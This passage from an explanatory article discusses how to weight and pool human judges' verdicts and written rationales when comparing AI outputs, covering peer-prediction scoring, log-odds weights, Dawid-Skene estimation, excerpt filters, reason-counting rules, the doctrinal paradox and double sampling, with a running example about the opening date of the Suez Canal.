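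The scheme also depends on what the other judge does. Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest writing is close to an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough and the other judge also writes carefully and honestly. Their experiments likewise replaced only one of the two reviews. If both judges use the same chatbot, each text is very easy to predict from the other, and both judges earn more than they would by doing the work themselves. On the Suez pair, two machine-written notes praising A's thorough background would score highly against each other. The fourth judge's note, the only one that identifies the error, would score badly against either of them. It would also score badly if the other judges were honest but had all missed the date.

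Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy for verdicts. The operator runs a popular model on the same comparisons and groups the comparisons by the model's verdict. Within a group, a judge gains a point if her verdict on a comparison matches another judge's verdict on the same comparison, and loses a point if it matches that judge's verdict on a different one.

On pairs for which the model prefers A, two judges who copy the model always answer A. They always agree, both on the same pair and across different pairs, so their average score is 0. If two honest judges each choose A for 70% of these pairs and agree on 80% of them, they would agree across different pairs 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so their average score would be 0.22 (0.80 − 0.58).

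In tests with five language models and two sets of subjective labels, honest people's verdicts still correlated more strongly than the models' verdicts after this adjustment, if the cheats and the operator used the same model. But the models' verdicts usually retained some correlation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can catch people who copy a model's verdicts or answer at random on some of their tasks. An operator may need to verify many answers independently to catch someone who forms her own opinion and then deliberately mixes it with the model's.

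The method would also miss a judge who votes honestly but has a chatbot write the reason. To discourage this, an operator could try using a machine-written rationale as the synopsis in Lu and colleagues' scheme, so that a judge who submitted a similar rationale would earn almost nothing extra. A judge who found a wrong date herself and used a chatbot only to improve her sentence could still earn more, because she would have added the date.

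## How to weight explained judgments in a pooled result

An operator who has discarded the rationales she doesn't trust still has to combine the rest with the unexplained votes. If all four Suez verdicts count equally, A wins three to one. Weighting alone would make B win only if the fourth judge's explained verdict counted for more than three unexplained votes. How much weight it should get depends on how much more often judges who give reasons are right.

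### The weight of one verdict

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, that judges make their errors independently, and that they err equally often in either direction. A judge with accuracy *a* is then a/(1 − a) times as likely to vote for B when B is better as when A is. Her vote for B multiplies the odds on B by that amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote the weight

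weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

and chooses the answer with the larger total.

| Accuracy (a) | Weight | Votes at 0.65 that it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | None |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | None |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 7 |

If the crowd workers' accuracies from the search experiment applied here, 0.80 with an excerpt and 0.65 without, one explained judgment would outweigh two unexplained ones but not three. Given the four Suez verdicts, B would have a 38% chance of being right, so A would still win.

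The result is close enough for small changes in the assumptions to reverse it. If the three voters for A overlap by 0.2, the overlap model counts them as about 2.1 independent judges. Their combined weight falls to 1.33, just below the fourth judge's 1.39. (This is only a rough calculation, because that model deals with reported probabilities and not votes.)

The weight of 1.39 also does not depend on the note's content. It is the average for everyone who had to supply an excerpt, including those who copied something useless. Once somebody has looked up the date in an encyclopaedia, the fourth judge's general accuracy hardly matters, and the entry should outweigh any plausible number of votes at 0.65 accuracy.

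The two weights have a ratio of 2.2, but the sample-size formula made one judgment at 0.80 accuracy worth four at 0.65. The figures differ because the weight applies to a verdict the operator already has, while the sample size concerns verdicts she has yet to buy. An explained verdict counts 2.2 times as much and is also more likely to be right. Out of 100 explained verdicts, 80 are right and 20 wrong, a surplus of 60. For bare verdicts the surplus is 30. The average contribution towards the right answer is therefore 1.39 × 0.60, or 0.83, for an explained verdict and 0.62 × 0.30, or 0.19, for a bare one, a ratio of about 4.5.

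That ratio is 4.5 rather than 4 because it applies to several verdicts on one question. When an operator adds up single verdicts on thousands of prompts to measure a small lead, the best weights are proportional to 2a − 1, so an explained verdict gets twice the weight of an unexplained one, and the ratio of their contributions is four. In both cases, counting an explained verdict as four votes would give it too much weight.

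### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To use these weights, an operator has to know *a*. She can measure it by mixing in comparisons with known answers. If she has none, she can use Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to estimate it from how often judges agree.

The program starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It scores every judge against those verdicts, gives the more accurate judges more weight, and recalculates how likely each answer is to be right. It then rescores the judges and repeats until the figures stop changing. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can allow for a judge who picks the left-hand answer too often.

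This sounds circular, but agreement between independent judges does reveal something about their accuracy. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

agreement = 1/2 + (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)/2

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 59% of pairs and with Carl on 59%, while Ben and Carl agree on only 54.5%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 0.80 for Ana and 0.65 for each of the others, and we can calculate them without knowing any of the correct answers.

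However, to tell 59% from 54.5% reliably, the operator needs roughly a thousand pairs that all three have judged. In the experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, about 415 workers made the 3,500 judgments for each design, an average of between eight and nine each. That may be why the method added so little to the pooled bare votes. With so few judgments per person, it would be safer to estimate one accuracy for everyone who gave a reason and another for everyone who didn't.

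A voting site has the further problem that each prompt usually gets one vote, so no two judges have an item in common. The Bradley-Terry scores can provide the missing link. In a 2013 extension of the model, Xi Chen and colleagues gave each judge an accuracy of her own:

P(judge prefers A) = a × P(A beats B) + (1 − a) × P(B beats A)

A judge who keeps voting for models that lose to everyone else gets a low *a*, so her votes have less effect on the scores.

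Both methods treat disagreement with other judges as a sign of error. If the three voters for A usually favour long answers, they will agree with each other on many pairs, and the program will give them high accuracy estimates and the fourth judge, who checks facts, a low one. If her estimate falls below one half, her weight becomes negative, and her vote for B counts in favour of A.

### Keeping judges whose excerpts match

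McDonnell and colleagues also used the rationales to decide which verdicts to keep. They expected careful workers, who earn more by working quickly, to choose one of the first suitable passages on a page. Two workers who had read the page would then often copy the same lines, while a careless worker's excerpt would match nobody else's.

Their filter compares every pair of excerpts for a page and calculates the share of characters that match. It rounds the highest similarity down to the nearest tenth and uses the result as a threshold. The filter keeps a judgment if its excerpt is at least that similar to at least one other excerpt. Suppose the closest two of five excerpts have a similarity of 0.74, a third matches one of them at 0.71, and every other pair is below 0.40. The threshold is 0.70, so the program pools only those three judgments. A simpler version always keeps the three judgments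 with the best matches.

| Judgments pooled | Accuracy, two grades | Accuracy, three grades |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 92% | 84% |
| Three best matches | 93% | 91% |
| Those above the threshold | 96% | 91% |

On the two-grade scale, the threshold filter got about 28 more of the 700 pages right without extra judgments. Its 96% accuracy is about as high as could be expected on these pages. The researchers chose the rounding rule arbitrarily and never tuned it, so the gain doesn't come from careful fitting. But the filter needs at least three judgments of the same item, because with two it keeps both.

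The filter can also discard workers for finding a real passage. Workers typed a fixed phrase when a page contained no suitable text, which happened in about a tenth of cases. If two workers typed the phrase, they would match perfectly and the threshold would be 1.0, so any worker who had found a real passage would fall below it.

Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter assumes an unusual rationale indicates a worse verdict. That assumption would fail badly in the Suez comparison. The three judges who prefer A might all copy its opening sentence, while the fourth would copy "November 1869" from B. Her excerpt would match none of the others, so the filter would remove her judgment and leave a unanimous vote for A.

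The overlap model would instead give less weight to each judge whose excerpt matches others, because three judges who rely on the same sentence provide little more evidence than one. Either rule can be right, depending on the judges. The main danger with anonymous workers paid by the piece is that they don't read the answers, and matching excerpts show that they did. When judges are conscientious, matching excerpts mostly show that they noticed the same thing. An operator with both sorts of judges could discard excerpts that don't occur in either answer, which no honest judge would submit, and have someone check the remaining outliers.

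### Counting a judge's reasons

Another rule gives more weight to judges who offer more reasons. It comes from repliCATS, a project that asks groups of people to predict whether published findings in social science will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Each participant estimates a probability and writes down reasons, sees the others' estimates and reasons, discusses them and estimates again. Analysts then sort the written comments into distinct kinds of reason, and the rule, called ReasonWAgg, uses the number of kinds as the weight:

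pooled probability = sum of (number of reasons × probability) / total number of reasons

One method weights each estimate by the number of reasons given for it. If one participant gives three reasons for 80% and another gives one reason for 40%, the pooled figure is 70% instead of the plain average of 60%. A variant gives less weight to reasons that a participant uses often. If a participant complains of a small sample on 20 of 25 studies, each of those complaints counts as 0.2, while a reason she uses once counts as 0.96.

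Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested 21 pooling rules on 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The 25 participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, attended a two-day workshop in 2019. One rule gave more weight to people who gave more reasons. It looked promising because a preliminary analysis had found that these people were more accurate on average. But it ranked no higher than the middle on most measures, and it was among the weaker rules on the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants didn't record all their reasons because they could talk face to face.

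Wilkinson and Gould (2026), in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, give newer figures for four of the rules on the same 25 findings.

| Weight given to each participant | Findings classified correctly | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 0.936 | 0.152 |
| Number of reasons | 84% | 0.891 | 0.154 |
| Score on a quiz about research methods | 84% | 0.942 | 0.148 |
| Narrowness of the stated range | 84% | 0.929 | 0.137 |

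AUC is the chance that a finding that held up received a higher pooled probability than one that didn't. Thirteen findings held up and twelve did not, which makes 156 pairs. Equal weights put 146 pairs in the right order, and counting reasons put 139 in the right order. A difference of seven pairs is too small to show that counting reasons does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

The 25 findings were also unusually easy to predict. Some were famous, and Wilkinson and Gould think many participants already knew how the replications had turned out. On 37 new replications, the project's later forecasts had a median AUC of only 0.76 (Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*). That figure covers the project's pooled forecasts in general and doesn't isolate the reason-weighted ones. The *repliCATS-SCORE*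 dataset, which contains written reasoning on 4,000 findings, may allow a better test if enough of those findings have known outcomes.

For comparisons of AI outputs, counting reasons has a more basic weakness. A judge could list A's paragraphs, its background on trade and its pleasant tone as three reasons and get three times the weight of a judge who cited only the correct date, and a chatbot would list even more. Weights based on a rationale's quality are harder to inflate this way. But the forecasting scores were mostly useful for identifying weak reasoning, which suggests giving little weight to the poorest rationales and treating the rest alike.

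### Pooling the reasons before the verdicts

When a verdict depends on several points, an operator can pool the judges' views on each point and derive the verdict from the pooled views. The result may differ from that of a direct vote on the verdict.

Suppose the guidelines allow the one-sentence answer B to win only if its date is right and its brevity suits the question.

| Judge | Is B's date right? | Is B full enough? | Should B win? |
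|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet two out of three accept each condition for B to win while two out of three vote against B. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it arises in courts where several judges must agree on both the facts and the outcome. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any rule that treats all judges alike, and pools the views on each proposition in the same way without regard to views on other propositions, will sometimes produce inconsistent conclusions.

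So the operator has to choose between the two procedures, and she can calculate which is more often right. Suppose each of three judges is right on each point with probability 0.80, independently. A majority is then right on any one point 89.6% of the time. If B meets both conditions, pooling point by point gets the right verdict when both majorities are correct, which happens 0.896² = 80% of the time. A single judge votes for B only if she is right on both points, which has probability 0.64, so a majority vote of the three judges is right 70% of the time.

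| B meets | Voting on the verdict | Pooling point by point |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 70% | 80% |
| One condition | 93% | 91% |
| Neither | 99.5% | 98.9% |

Voting on the verdict does slightly better whenever B should lose, partly because two mistakes can cancel out. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2006) worked out the general case in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*. Pooling the points is better for reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, but voting directly on the verdict is sometimes more accurate if only the verdict matters.

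The difference can be much greater in larger crowds. If judges are right on each point 65% of the time and B meets both conditions, each judge has a 42% chance of voting for B. Among 101 such judges, B wins the vote about 6% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that chance further. Pooling the same judges' views point by point gives the right verdict more than 99% of the time.

Free-text rationales don't supply the table this method needs. Three of the four Suez judges didn't mention the date, but that doesn't mean they voted for 1859. If the operator treated each reason as a proposal and counted only the judges who mentioned it as supporters, the fourth judge's point about the date would lose three to one. She would have to turn that judge's note into a question, "Did the canal open in 1869?", and put it to the others. Asking questions also lets her consult different people on different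 points, giving more weight to a historian's view on the date and to an ordinary user's view on whether one sentence is enough.

Someone must also decide beforehand how the points combine. That is feasible for a factual question with written guidelines, but nobody has a formula for turning "warmer" and "less formal" into a verdict on a condolence letter.

### Votes on many items, reasons on a few

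The rules so far combine judgments of the same comparison. An operator who wants to know how often B beats A across many prompts has another option. She can collect cheap votes on N items and expensive explained judgments on n of them, chosen at random, and use the second set to correct the first:

estimate = explained average on n items + λ × (vote average on N items − vote average on the same n items)

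The factor λ sets how much the votes influence the pooled result. If votes and explained judgments vary about equally, the best value of λ is *r*, the correlation between the two on the same item.

Suppose explained judgments favour B on 54% of the small sample, and bare votes favour it on 47% of the same items. On the full set, votes favour B on only 45%, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain prompts that suit B. With r = 0.8, the estimate is 54 + 0.8 × (45 − 47), or 52.4%. This estimate uses the votes to correct for the choice of prompts, but excludes the voters' general tilt towards A, which perhaps comes from a preference for longer outputs.

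If σ² is the variance of a single judgment, the estimate has a variance of about

σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

Let *c* be the price of an explained judgment and *c′* that of a vote. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

n/N = √[(1 − r²)c′ / (r²c)]

Compared with spending the whole budget on explained judgments, the variance is then lower by

1 − [√(1 − r²) + r√(c′/c)]²

If explained judgments cost $1 each and votes cost 5 cents, an operator with a budget of $1,000 could buy 1,000 explained judgments and get a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If r is 0.8, buying about 770 explained judgments and 4,590 votes instead would lower the error to 1.2 points.

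| Price of an explained judgment, in votes | Variance saved, r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None | 3% |
| 5 | None | 8% | 46% |
| 20 | 4% | 39% | 72% |

"None" means she should buy only explained judgments. The mixed design is pointless when excerpts add 7% to the price, as they did in the search experiment.

High correlations are also harder to reach than the table might suggest. If verdicts divide about evenly between A and B, a correlation of 0.8 means the bare vote matches the explained judgment on 90% of items, and 0.5 means 75%. If bare votes are right 65% of the time, explained judgments are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the correlation would be only 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Even free votes would then reduce the variance by just 3%. Averaging many votes on each item would help, but the correlation could never exceed 0.6, because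 the explained judgments are wrong a fifth of the time.

An automatic judge may therefore be a better source of cheap verdicts than a crowd. Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction, called double sampling, since the 1930s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) develops it for machine predictions, using a large set of predictions in place of the votes and a small set of human labels to correct them. As long as people label a random sample of the same kind of items, even a badly biased machine won't bias the estimate, though poor predictions will make it less precise.

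The correction treats explained judgments as the standard. If asking for reasons distorts verdicts on matters of taste, as it did with the jams, the estimate will include that distortion. The correction also uses only the verdicts, so the operator still has to read the notes to learn why votes and explained judgments differ.

### Judges with different tastes

All these weights assume that some judges are closer to the truth than others, but in visual design there may be no correct answer. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. On average, two designers agreed on the better screen 62% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

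Thirteen of the designers later explained in writing their choices on 106 of the most contested pairs, where the group had split 55 to 45 or closer. A language model found four recurring disagreements in their 1,378 rationales. Some designers preferred calm screens with few options, while others preferred screens that showed more information. They also disagreed over light or dark colours, decorative pictures or plain function, and whether a screen should emphasize one main action or offer many.

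These are differences in priorities, which the votes alone couldn't have shown. A 50–50 split looks the same whether half the designers missed a fault or half of them like dark screens. Dawid and Skene's method would treat both cases as error and give less weight to whichever designers agreed least with the rest.

The study also gives a rare indication of how long rationales take to write. The designers spent about 90 minutes on 600 votes, or nine seconds each, and about three hours on 106 rationales, or 100 seconds each. A rationale therefore took around eleven times as long as a vote. Some of the extra time may have arisen because the contested pairs were probably harder than average and the designers had to look at each pair again to explain their earlier choices.

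For such comparisons, weights should reflect whose preferences the operator cares about. If a third of an app's users like dense screens, judges who like them should have about a third of the influence, regardless of how many are on the panel. The operator could also report two rankings, or predict each person's taste separately. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on each designer's votes, and it predicted that designer's other votes with 60.2% accuracy. A model trained on everyone's votes reached 57.5%, even though it had twenty times as many votes to learn from. The difference is small, and part of it could be chance. Neither model used the written reasons.

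### Judges who write less, or nothing

Any weight based on the text shifts influence to people who write well. One rule that Hanea and colleagues tried gives more weight to longer comments, which favours people with time to spare and those writing in their first language. An equally accurate judge who writes haltingly would lose influence.

This can change a result. In an invented example, 30% of judges are writing in a second language, and 80% of them prefer the plainer of two answers, while only 40% of the other judges do. With equal weights, the plainer answer wins with 52%. If the operator takes brief notes as a sign of low accuracy and gives the second-language judges a weight of 0.62 and the others 1.39, the judges for whom plain language matters most count for less because they write plainly, and the plainer answer loses with 46%.

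An operator can reduce the problem by letting judges write or dictate in their own language. She can also score the separate points in a note rather than its prose, as the Qwen team's method does. If she has comparisons with known answers, she should check whether judges with low writing scores are also less accurate than others in their language group, because if they aren't, the score is measuring fluency.

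Optional comments cause a similar distortion. Suppose 520 of 1,000 visitors prefer A and 480 prefer B, but B's supporters comment more often because A annoys them. If 5% of A's supporters and 15% of B's leave a comment, the site receives 26 explained votes for A and 72 for B. Giving each of these the weight of 2.2 ordinary votes cuts A's share from 52% to just over 49%, so A loses. Counting only the explained votes would leave A with 27%.

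Here the site could correct the imbalance, because it knows how everyone voted and can see that B's supporters comment three times as often. But it doesn't know how commenters differ from silent voters on the same side. The commenters may be better informed or just angrier. A site can avoid guessing by asking a random selection of visitors to explain their votes and recording how many refuse. Otherwise, optional comments are best used as the *Voice Showdown* leaderboard uses them, to find faults and not to change the ranking.

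### The case for equal weights

Weighting judges unequally improves a panel's accuracy surprisingly little when the weights are right and can reduce it a good deal when they are wrong. Suppose one judge explains her judgments and four others only vote, each with an accuracy of 0.65. If the explaining judge's accuracy is 0.80, giving her vote the ideal weight of 2.2 raises the panel's accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple majority. If her accuracy is also 0.65, the same weight lowers the panel's accuracy by six points.

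| Explained judge's true accuracy | Panel's accuracy, equal weights | Panel's accuracy, weight of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 76% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 84% | 90% |

Operators rarely know judges' accuracies well enough to be sure which row applies. If one judge is right 65% of the time and another 80%, and each answers 20 test questions, the worse judge will match or beat the better one nearly one time in five. Changes in the task add uncertainty, since a judge who is excellent on history may be poor on code.

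Hanea and colleagues looked for weights that would beat equal ones and concluded that it wasn't clear whether the extra information was worth collecting. Most of the other rules outperformed the plain average, though by narrow margins. But the rule that did best overall also gives every judge the same weight. It pushes the plain average away from 50% to correct for the caution that averaging produces, so that on the replication data an average of 60% becomes 77%. This improves the result when the average is on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of the questions, and worsens it otherwise. On the Suez question, it would make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

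The number of available rules is another reason for caution. The software that Gould, Gray and colleagues (2026) describe in *aggreCAT* offers 29. An operator who tries all 29 on a few dozen known answers will probably find one that beats the plain average by luck. She should choose a rule using one set of comparisons and test it on another.

In the panel of five, the weight of 2.2 helps only if the explained judge's accuracy is above about 0.78. If the true accuracy is 0.80, the operator would need about a thousand explained judgments with known answers to be confident that it is above 0.78. With fewer, she can give the fourth Suez judge one vote like everyone else and spend a minute checking the date that judge gave.
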